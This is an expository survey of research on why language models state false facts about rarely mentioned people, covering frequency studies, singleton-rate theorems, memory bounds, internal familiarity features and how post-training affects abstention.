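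Liu and colleagues attribute most of the correct answers below the cut-offs to transfer from English. Many of these answers were about attributes with few possible values, such as continent or religion, so the model may have guessed some of them. But the model's internal representations of a question and its English version were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it got wrong, which supports the transfer explanation.

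Across all languages, the correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of recall was 0.93. This is compatible with the much weaker correlations for Pythia, because the probability of recall is an average over a group of facts, which hides the differences between individual facts with the same count.

Christoph and colleagues replace the threshold with a smooth curve. They model the probability that a model answers correctly after x mentions of a fact as

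F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

L₀ is the error rate that remains no matter how often the fact appears, x₀ sets the starting point, and α measures how quickly a model benefits from more mentions. The best fit had L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88, while α ranged from 0.084 for the small GPT-2 model to 0.120 for the medium-sized LLaMA model. These values give the following probabilities.

| Mentions | Small GPT-2 | Medium-sized LLaMA |
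|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

The 12% accuracy at zero mentions reflects correct guesses, facts learned indirectly and mentions that the count missed. The curve has no threshold at which a fact becomes known, and it underestimates accuracy on frequently mentioned facts. The small GPT-2 model scored 83% on facts with at least 1,024 mentions.

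The wording of the mentions also matters. Gottesman and colleagues checked whether passages that mention both the subject and the answer name them explicitly or use substitutes such as "he" or "the 47th president". Among facts with more than 1,000 such passages, the ones their largest model got right had a higher share of explicit names than the ones it got wrong. Facts with ten passages or fewer nearly always had explicit names, whether or not the model learned them, so something else must determine which rare facts it retains. The model also got some facts wrong that it had gotten right at earlier checkpoints, including very frequent ones.

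The choice of what to count can matter more than any of this. Suppose a corpus has 400 documents containing the name of Ragna Vollestrand, an invented geologist who was born in Molde and works in Bergen.

| Documents | Number |
|---|---|
| Containing the name | 400 |
| About the geologist, not a handball player with the same name | 340 |
| About the geologist and mentioning Bergen | 90 |
| About the geologist and mentioning Molde | 6 |
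| Stating that she was born in Molde | 1 |

Five of the six documents that mention Molde quote her about a landslide there. The slope for BLOOM-176B would suggest an accuracy of about 40% for 400 relevant documents and less than 25% for six. Even six is too high a count, because only one document states her birthplace. When Wei and colleagues inserted a single copy of a biography into web text, it had almost no measurable effect. The singleton rate is the share of facts in the training data that appear exactly once, as her birthplace does.

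A model trained on this corpus might well learn that Vollestrand is a geologist and works in Bergen. If asked for her birthplace, it would be more likely to answer Bergen than Molde, because Bergen appears with her name fifteen times as often. Its biography of her would be partly accurate, which would make the false birthplace harder to notice. Entity linking would remove the handball player from the count, but the model could still say that the geologist played handball.

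### Errors on facts the model can recall

Some errors have little to do with how well known the subject is. In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA 2, a post-trained model, answers one wording of a question correctly and fails on another. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. After "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it wrote that this was not clear from the biographical information provided, although the prompt contained none.

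The researchers sorted about 200 such failures into wrong answers, expressions of uncertainty and irrelevant text, and compared them with each subject's Wikipedia page views over a year. Wrong answers made up slightly more than half of the failures at every level of popularity, from under 10,000 views to over a million. In a larger comparison, less popular subjects had only slightly more errors.

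The comparison of error types can't show whether failures are more common for obscure people, because each level of popularity contributed about 50 cases. The selection of facts also hides much of the effect of frequency, because Jiang and colleagues included a fact among these failures only if the model had answered correctly at least once. This leaves out facts that the model never learned because they were too rare. The results are therefore compatible with the corpus studies. Frequency strongly affects whether a model retains a fact, and the wording of the prompt can determine whether a retained fact appears in the answer.

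## Why fitting the training text produces errors on rare facts

Pretraining discourages a model from leaving out a person's birthday, even when it has retained nothing about the date. New text will mention birthdays that the training text did not, so a model that predicts text well has to assign some probability to statements of birthdays it hasn't seen. It has no information about which dates are right, so most of that probability goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala turned this reasoning into a theorem in 2023, and Kalai and colleagues generalised it in 2025.

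### Estimating what the text leaves out

Suppose a small corpus contains 20 sentences that each state someone's birthday.

| Person | Sentences stating the birthday |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 8 |
| Marie Curie | 5 |
| A regional politician | 3 |
| Four people with one obituary each | 4 (one each) |

We can estimate how often the next such sentence will give a birthday missing from the corpus by hiding one of the 20 sentences at random. Four of the 20 come from obituaries, and if one of these is hidden, the other 19 sentences do not contain its birthday. The chance of a new birthday is therefore about 20%.

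This is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It uses the share of observations that occur exactly once to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything not yet observed. It works for any set of underlying frequencies, as long as the observations are independent draws from the same source. Twenty sentences are far too few for a reliable estimate. With a million sentences, the error is below about 0.6 percentage points with 99% probability, according to the bound that Kalai and colleagues use.

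The 20% is the singleton rate, which is a share of sentences, not people. Four of the seven people in the table (57%) are mentioned only once, but they account for only 20% of the mentions. Kalai and Vempala note that when a few names are very common and many are very rare, a constant fraction of the names often appear exactly once even as the dataset grows.

### From unseen facts to false statements

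Kalai and Vempala assume an idealised setting in which each training document states at most one fact, every stated fact is true, and the documents are drawn independently from an unchanging source. They also assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They call this last assumption regularity.

In this setting, a calibrated model trained on the 20 sentences would devote about 20% of its output to birthdays outside the corpus. Each new person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so nearly all of that output would be false. The theorem says that, with at least 99% probability,

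hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300·F/H − 7/√n

F is the number of true facts, H the number of possible false statements and n the number of training documents. The last two terms are negligible when the corpus is large and each fact has an enormous number of false alternatives, as with facts about who ate what, where and when. But if the facts are only birthdays, with 364 false dates for every true one, the third term is 0.82, which leaves almost nothing of the bound. The 2025 theorem fixes this problem.

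The result also predicts which kinds of fact a base model will invent. If half of all posts about people's lunches describe a lunch that nobody else mentions, about half of the lunches a calibrated model describes should be made up. The titles of academic papers, however, recur in CVs, indexes and other papers' references, so Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to invent references. Models still do, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause.

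### Judging a statement and writing one

Kalai and colleagues reached a more general bound by comparing writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. In their "Is-It-Valid" problem, half of the test statements are true ones, drawn as they occur in the training text, and half are false ones picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do this task. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and otherwise rejects it. The bound is

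err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

For example, suppose the birthdays of 1,000 people come up equally often, always in the same wording. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and has never seen the other 200. It gives each known birthday its correct probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 20% evenly over every pairing of the other 200 people with the 365 dates.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
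|---|---|---|
| V | the valid statements | 1,000 |
| E | the plausible false statements | 364,000 |
| err_iiv | the share of test statements the model misjudges | 0.10 |
| δ | the gap between the model and the training distribution in the total probability of the accepted statements | 0 |
| err | the share of the model's own output that is false | 0.199 |

The model rejects every statement about the strangers, because each has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold. It therefore misclassifies 20% of the true statements, which make up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. The bound requires an error rate of at least 0.20 − 0.003 − 0 = 0.197, slightly below the actual 0.199.

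The proof treats false acceptances and false rejections separately. Each false statement the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test but more than 1/|E| of the model's output, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as in judging. The model gives the rejected statements the same total probability as the training distribution does, to within δ. At most |V| of these statements are true, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they receive at most |V|/|E| of the model's probability. The rest of the probability it gives to rejected statements goes to false ones.

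The bound holds for every model, including one that makes no errors. A model that outputs only the 800 known birthdays has an error rate of zero, but it gives the accepted statements a total probability of 1, while the training distribution gives them 0.8. Its δ is 0.2, which puts the bound just below zero. A model can therefore avoid these errors only if its δ is large.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

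The pretraining loss penalises a model that only recites birthdays from its training text. Such a model gives the 200 other birthdays a probability of zero, so the penalty is infinite when one of them appears in new text. A model that assigns 1% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen will write few false ones, but its average penalty will be 0.43 higher than that of the calibrated model, which assigns them 20%.

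Kalai and colleagues give a general version of this argument. They multiply the probability of every accepted statement by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to one. At s = 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change to s in one direction will reduce the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. Any model flexible enough to make this adjustment should end up with a small δ.

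This is a weak form of calibration because it compares only one total at one threshold. A model that gives every plausible statement the same probability passes with a δ of zero. The argument also averages the loss over all the text the source could produce, not only the sentences in the corpus. A model trained many times on the same sentences can lower its loss on them by giving less probability to everything else, and δ may then grow.

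The argument applies to base models because post-training can pursue goals other than fitting the training text. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. In a summary of their work, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. They say hallucinations persist after post-training largely because benchmarks reward guessing, and they propose a different way of scoring.

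### The theorem about facts that appear once

To apply the bound to questions, Kalai and colleagues add prompts, such as a request for a particular person's birthday, which arrive with fixed frequencies. Each prompt has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. The training text gives that answer with some probability and otherwise says "I don't know", which also counts as valid. The singleton rate sr is the number of prompts that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With at least 99% probability,

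err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt. For birthdays it is 364, so the second term is only 0.005, whereas the 2023 bound subtracted 0.82.

The proof relies on the fact that training cannot depend on answers missing from the training data. We can therefore treat those answers as if they were drawn at random after training. Whatever the model accepts or rejects, its judgements on prompts with unseen answers are then no better than a coin toss on average. The misclassification rate is therefore at least roughly half the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

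Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data (a singleton rate of 20%), a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The exact guarantee is weaker for smaller training sets. With δ equal to zero, it is an error rate of at least 7.7% for a million training examples and at least 18% for 100 million. The upper bound nearly matches, since some calibrated method has an error rate that, with 99% probability, is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

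That method memorises every answer in the training text, including those that appear once, and guesses only for people whose birthdays it never saw, so all of its errors concern those people. The number of singletons can be used to estimate how many such people there are, but the theorem does not imply that a model will get the singletons wrong. Real models often do, but that failure has to do with how they learn and store facts.

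The bounds apply to the average error over all prompts, weighted by how often each prompt comes up. An average error of 20% is compatible with almost no errors on questions about Einstein and a 99.7% error rate on a stranger's birthday, if the model always tries to answer. Someone who asks only about obscure people is using a different mix of prompts from the one in the theorem. Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a biography as an error if it contains any falsehood, in which case the bounds don't show how many of its details are false.

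Adding statements such as "date of birth unknown" to the training text does not remove the errors. If 5% of biographies of little-known people contain this phrase, a calibrated model will write it in about 5% of its own biographies of such people, even when it has learned none of their birthdays. The model reproduces how often the biographers did not know the date, which has little to do with which dates the model has retained.

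### Whether word-by-word completion is the cause

Kalai and Vempala argue that writing one word at a time is not a statistical cause of hallucination, contrary to the explanation that a model invents a date because it has already written "was born on" and has to continue. A document's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so learning to predict the next token is the same objective as fitting whole documents. A model that produced an entire biography at once, with the same probabilities, would be wrong just as often.

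In 2025 Kalai and colleagues likewise wrote that the autocomplete view is no more significant than the fact that people speak one word at a time. They attributed the errors to fitting the distribution of language, though a specific architecture could add more errors. Both papers set aside limits on computation. A real transformer, the type of network behind most language models, may begin a sentence it cannot finish truthfully.

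The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), names next-word prediction as a source of "statistical pressure" towards hallucination and gives the example of an autocomplete system that fabricates Kalai's birthday. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, also lists next-word pretraining as the reason hallucinations arise. But the main theorem is the same in the journal version and still does not use the order of the words, because next-word prediction is only the method most developers use to fit the distribution.

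The diffusion models that Guo and Tan tested support the statistical account, because they also fabricated without writing from left to right.

Continuing from earlier words explains errors that the theorems do not cover, such as GPT-4's false factorisation of 9677, which did not come from a missing fact. Kalai and Vempala also mention a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which may have no true completion. Fitting the text explains why a base model gives false birthdays substantial probability. The prompt and the earlier words largely determine which false statements it writes.

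### Tests with controlled singleton rates

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. Each model trained on 10,000 film facts with six parts (actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year) and then generated 10,000 of its own. The researchers drew the number of repetitions of each fact from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts are very common and most are rare, and changed its shape to vary the singleton rate.

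As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. This is compatible with the theorem only because miscalibration rose as well. The slope also depends on the type of model. A bigram model predicts each item from only the one before it, so it can join the beginning of one film's entry to the end of another's wherever they share an item. Miao and Kearns found that the exact coefficients varied greatly between models and datasets, and drew only qualitative conclusions.

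They then fine-tuned two sizes each of the older language models T5 and GPT-2 on 10,000 synthetic biographies, which gave details such as birth date, college and employer. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with lower singleton rates learned faster, hallucinated less in freely generated text and answered direct prompts better.

Because the bound subtracts miscalibration, the researchers also tried to reduce hallucination by making the models less calibrated. They trained the small T5 model normally for about two thirds of the run, on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, then repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct prompts stayed about the same after the repetition began, while it kept improving slowly in a model trained without it.

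The 40% figure is a poor guide to Pythia or LLaMA 2. Like GPT-2, these models are decoder-only, meaning they use a single network to continue a text, whereas T5 has a separate network for reading its input. In GPT-2, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8 to 10%. Repeating biographies at both stages had almost no effect in any of the four models.

The type of test matters even more for obscure people. In free generation, no person is specified, so the model can make fewer errors by writing more often about the people in the repeated biographies, a side effect Miao and Kearns warn about. The reduction in errors may disappear when a prompt names an obscure person.

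### Errors from limited memory

A model with perfect memory could satisfy all of these theorems while inventing birthdays only for people missing from its training text, but real models have limited memory. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) study what errors a model would make if it used that limited memory as well as possible. They assume a closed world, in which any claim outside a fixed set of known facts counts as false. The model then only has to distinguish those facts from a vast number of other plausible claims, a task called membership testing.

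A Bloom filter is a compact tool for such tasks. It accepts every item on its list, but also some items that are not on it. A guest list that stores only initials works in a similar way. The person at the door admits every guest, but also a few strangers whose initials match, and cannot tell them apart. Longer entries would keep out more strangers but take up more paper.

Guo and Li prove that the minimum memory per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the model's confidence scores for facts and for non-facts. They measure error by the average logarithmic penalty on each group. The best solution gives every fact the same high score. It gives most non-facts a score of zero and the remaining share, q, the same score as the facts. The memory this takes is

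bits per fact = log₂(1/q)

With 5 bits of memory per fact, one false claim in 32 looks exactly like a fact to the model. For birthdays, that would be about 11 wrong dates per person. With 10 bits, it is one in 1,024, or about one wrong date for every three people. No confidence threshold can remove these errors without also rejecting the facts. If a model may reject some facts, it can accept fewer false claims with the same memory. But as the number of possible claims grows, the memory needed to accept no false claims grows without limit, unless the model rejects everything.

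Experiments agreed fairly well with the prediction. Guo and Li trained very small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Some non-facts scored as high as the facts. In the model with one parameter per string, the divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12% above the theoretical minimum. When they fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B on random ID numbers or real ISBNs, the divergence was 14 to 22% above the minimum.

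This theory covers errors that the singleton argument does not. Even if every relevant fact is in the training text, a model with too little memory can confuse true and false claims. But the experiments trained the models on labelled false claims, and base models get no such labels. The theorem also treats every fact as equally important, so it doesn't explain why errors are most common on rare facts. Guo and Li suggest that grammar and other regular knowledge take up memory first because they reduce the training loss more.

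### Innovation as a weaker condition

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucination by being badly calibrated. They define the innovation rate as the total probability that a model assigns to statements absent from its training data. If all the training data are true, a model that hallucinates must have a nonzero innovation rate. They prove that a model with a nonzero innovation rate almost always hallucinates, under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true.

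If a model spreads its probability over many new statements, most of it goes to false ones because they are much more numerous. If it concentrates the probability on a few, it will almost certainly miss the true ones because it has no way to pick them out. If at most one in 365 unseen statements is true, then with 99% probability at least 73% of the model's new output is false, whether or not the model is calibrated.

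Calibration is therefore sufficient for hallucination but not necessary. A calibrated model has to innovate whenever the training text leaves something out, but an uncalibrated model that innovates will hallucinate too. The result holds for a training corpus of any size. Under the same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound becomes uninformative as the corpus grows, and they needed a further assumption to avoid this.

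In the supporting experiment, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and had people and language models judge whether each new text could be a review. The failure rate closely followed the innovation rate, but this provides little evidence about factual errors because a believable review can still be untrue.

### Assumptions that real text breaks

| Assumption | What happens in real text | Likely effect |
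|---|---|---|
| Every training statement is true | Web pages contain mistakes | More errors than the bound suggests |
| Each fact has one wording | Writers phrase a birthday in many ways | Probably more errors |
| Documents are independent | Websites copy one another | Too few singletons in the count, so it underestimates the missing mass |
| Prompts follow the training distribution | Users ask about whomever they like | More errors if they ask about rarer people |
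| Unseen statements are equally likely to be true | A name suggests a country | Fewer errors on details that a model can guess |

Kalai and his co-authors usually reply that they are proving a minimum error rate under ideal conditions, so messier data should only raise it. This is convincing when the training text contains falsehoods, but not when the facts follow patterns. Kalai and Vempala say that if many people ate predictable lunches, models could learn the patterns and hallucinate less. One version of their theorem allows some regularities, but its guarantee weakens as those regularities get stronger. The argument is therefore strong for obscure people's birthdays but weak for their nationalities, which are more predictable.

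In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) also reject the regularity assumption, because it would make correct scientific predictions almost impossible. They add a group of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle. If each has a probability p of being true, the expected ratio of correct to false statements is p/(1 − p). For example, if there is a 14% chance that Halvor Ellensvik was born in Oslo, guessing Oslo in such cases would give about one correct answer for every six wrong ones. In their experiments on materials and DNA sequences, training sets with more singletons led to more correct discoveries, so a high singleton rate can accompany useful guesses as well as errors.

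The quantities in the theorems are also hard to measure. Kalai and Vempala concede that measuring calibration over pieces of information may be intractable, because one fact can be worded in many ways. To count singletons, researchers must find statements of a fact, not just mentions of a name.

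## Whether the model registers an unfamiliar name, and what further training does with that

A base model that fits its training text will state birthdays it has never seen, but it may still process an unfamiliar name differently from a familiar one. Its internal state after "Halvor Ellensvik" could differ in some consistent way from its state after "Albert Einstein", even though it continues both prompts with equally matter-of-fact sentences. Post-training could then teach the model to give an answer such as "I don't know" when its internal state is the kind that follows unfamiliar names.

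### Early tests of self-knowledge

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Nearly all of their experiments began with models that had no post-training, so they provide evidence about base models, though it is old.

On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. The researchers then replaced the last option with "none of the above", which is the closest such a test comes to letting a model abstain. Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. Putting 20 solved examples in the prompt didn't help.

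The models were better at judging a particular answer. They answered a question and then, in a second prompt, judged whether the proposed answer was true or false. Without examples, the probability they gave to "true" usually stayed near 50%. With 20 examples, these probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall.

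Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they could answer a question. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". They added an extra output to the network and trained it to predict the label.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model can answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen question it can't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. After training on trivia alone, AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic but only 0.606 for story completion and 0.624 for school mathematics problems.

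A model could score well on this test by learning which questions are generally hard. To check, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had different pretraining data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's. The researchers had retrained the whole network to make the prediction, so the result shows that a base model can be trained to predict which questions it will answer correctly. An unmodified base model might not use the information that makes this prediction possible.

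### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for this information directly in the internal state. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an internal state as the sum of a few patterns from a very large set. Researchers call these patterns features, and many correspond to something a person can recognise. The autoencoders were trained on the base versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

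The researchers asked the models for attributes of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than the other. For example, a feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75.

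Some features separated known from unknown names well for all four kinds of entity, and the best ones were in the middle layers of the network. One was active on known names such as LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. Another was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown", the altered title "20 Angry Men" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The "unknown" features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Llama 3.1 8B had similar features.

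The researchers tested whether the features influence refusals in the chat version of Gemma 2, which its developers had trained to decline some questions. They strengthened one feature at a time by adding its pattern to the model's internal state at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the 2-billion-parameter model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. When they altered the network so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" pattern, refusals dropped sharply.

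These interventions were strong, adding a pattern about twice as large as the internal state, and their effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. But because features found in a base model controlled refusals in its chat version, Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training probably reused a distinction the base model already made.

The distinction between known and unknown names also affects how Gemma 2 recalls facts. Some of its attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, retrieve an entity's attributes from its name. These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduced their attention even to a known name. A base model may therefore retrieve less about an unfamiliar person but still write a birth date for them.

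This evidence has two gaps for obscure people. The only people in the dataset were basketball players, and the features apply to a whole name, whereas a biography needs many separate facts. Ragna Vollestrand, the invented geologist whose name appears in 400 documents, might count as known because the model can give her profession and city of work. The features would then not indicate that the model has retained nothing about her birthplace.

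### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a post-trained model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, uses such features. When they gave it "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it completed the sentence with "pickleball", as a base model might. When they asked for Batkin's sport in a chat, it replied with an apology that it could not find a definitive record of him.

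In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features for unfamiliar names, which tend to activate for any name, strengthen that group. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress both groups, and the model answers "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated these "known" features for the unfamiliar name Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport.

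The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known" features, which inhibited the model's refusal to answer. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that recognizing a name appears to be separate from retrieving facts about it. The model may therefore be estimating how likely it is to know about someone without checking what it can recall.

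This account covers only part of the process. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude refuse the question about Jordan, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

### The margin between answering and abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how strongly a model leans towards answering before it produces its first token. A language model gives every possible token a score, or logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers collected the tokens with which models begin responses such as "Unsure" or "Beyond my knowledge" and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The margin is

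Δ = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token

For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, meaning that its most likely answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. A negative margin means that the abstaining token is more probable. The sign of the margin matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

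Nguyen and colleagues tested ten post-trained models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three datasets. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, but it still favoured answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. That rate ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

The researchers then identified the parts of each network that determine the margin, about 5% of the total in a typical model. Parts that favour answering were more concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining tended to act later and often too weakly to make the model abstain. Moderately strengthening the abstaining parts reduced the share of unanswerable questions answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions refused from 32.0% to 41.5%.

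A small classifier that took the signals from these parts as separate inputs was correct 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin, which adds them together, and it cut needless refusals to 12.7%. So these models contained more information about answerability than their choices reflected.

None of the three datasets tests knowledge of obscure people. One consists of questions with no definitive answer, and the other two pair each question with a text that lacks the information needed to answer it. A question about a real person's birthplace has an answer, but the model may lack it. The study also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, which include most fabrication about real people.

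The direct evidence from base models therefore consists of Kadavath and colleagues' tests and the features Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2. The steered refusals, Claude's default circuit and the commit-abstain margin all come from post-trained models, so they show what a model can do with a familiarity signal after developers have taught it to abstain.

### Teaching a model to decline

Finished lists in a prompt can lead some base models to stop early, but post-training can teach a model to decline without examples. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes one method, based on the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge.

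Llama 3's developers take a passage from the pretraining data and have the model write a factual question about it. The model then answers the question several times without the passage and judges its answers against the passage. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, which becomes the target response for that question in further training.

Suppose the passage is the only document that gives Vollestrand's birthplace, which is Molde. If the model keeps answering "Bergen", the developers train it to say that it doesn't know. If it answers "Molde", they don't change that answer. They train refusals only on questions this particular model gets wrong. Training it to refuse questions about a fixed list of obscure people would also teach it to decline some it could have answered.

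Meta's method can work beyond the questions in its training data only if the model's failures have something in common inside the network. The features in base Gemma 2 could plausibly be what they share. The method could teach a model to refuse when such a feature is active, although nobody seems to have traced this in Llama 3 during training.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training can also weaken the link between how familiar a subject is to the model and whether the model answers. Annotators who write example answers may include facts the base model hasn't learned, and the model is then trained to give details it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this effect on a base version of Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They first sorted questions by how well the model could already answer them, using ten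 prompts for each question.

| Category | The base model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right at temperature zero | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right at temperature zero | 23% |
| Weakly known | Right only in some samples at a higher temperature | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

Scott McGrew's occupation, journalist, was weakly known. At temperature zero the model called him a film director or an actor, but it sometimes answered "journalist" when sampling.

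The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes over the data. If training stopped then, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes, it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the separate questions had fallen.

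A simple equation described the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. If half of the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half has a predicted score of about 40.6%. Once it has also learned the unknown half, its predicted score drops to 36.4%.

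The damage was greatest when all the training facts were unknown. After 50 passes, the model trained on them answered 55.8% of the highly known test questions correctly, down from 95.6% at the early stopping point. A model trained on "maybe known" facts still scored 97.5%.

These losses were on facts the model could previously recall. Accuracy on unknown test questions never exceeded 3.2% in these comparisons, so it could barely fall. The experiment shows that learning unfamiliar facts can cause errors about better-known subjects. It measured only accuracy, so it can't show whether the model became more likely to invent details about unfamiliar people.

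Kang and colleagues studied that question in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024). According to the summary in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), fine-tuned models respond to unknown questions by imitating the responses attached to unknown examples in their fine-tuning data. If an annotator writes a confident biography of a botanist the base model can't identify, the model learns to give confident details about unfamiliar names. If the annotator writes "I don't know" instead, the model learns to decline. This would explain why Meta's method attaches refusals to questions the model fails.

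### Rewarding false statements by accident

Newer models often write out their reasoning before they answer. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on the final answer, so when that answer is correct, training also reinforces any false statements in the reasoning that led to it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tracked what happens to such statements in six open models. In their illustration, a model asked for the world's highest mountain considers the idea that Everest is in Arizona, rejects it and correctly answers "Mount Everest", and the reward applies to the whole text, including the false claim about Arizona.

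The researchers turned each false statement into a multiple-choice question and gave it to versions of the model saved before and after the reward. After the reward, the models chose the false statement more often, by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. The models retained statements they had explicitly retracted in their reasoning almost as well as the others. Rewarding a false statement also made the model 7.23% less likely, on average, to abstain on that point later.

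A model that chooses a false statement from a list might not write it unprompted, so Atmakuru and Goyal also measured the statements' probability given only the question. This probability rose sharply after the reward and stayed higher.

The effect was strongest on hard questions, where few attempts led to a correct answer. These could include questions about little-known people, but only if the model sometimes answers them correctly. The researchers left out questions with no correct attempt because those earned no reward. This kind of reinforcement might therefore make a false detail about a person more persistent if the model can answer some questions about them, but it wouldn't occur if the model can answer none.

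### Facts that a model has stored but doesn't recall

Newer models can also store a fact without being able to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to measure how often this happens in 13 post-trained models.

To test whether a model had encoded a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. Similar prompts drew stored facts out of Allen-Zhu and Li's models. They counted a fact as encoded if most gradable responses to either prompt were right.

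The test for whether a fact counted as known was stricter. Without that text, the model had to answer four questions about the fact correctly most of the time. Two asked for it in the original direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first gig, and two in reverse, such as which band first played at that club.

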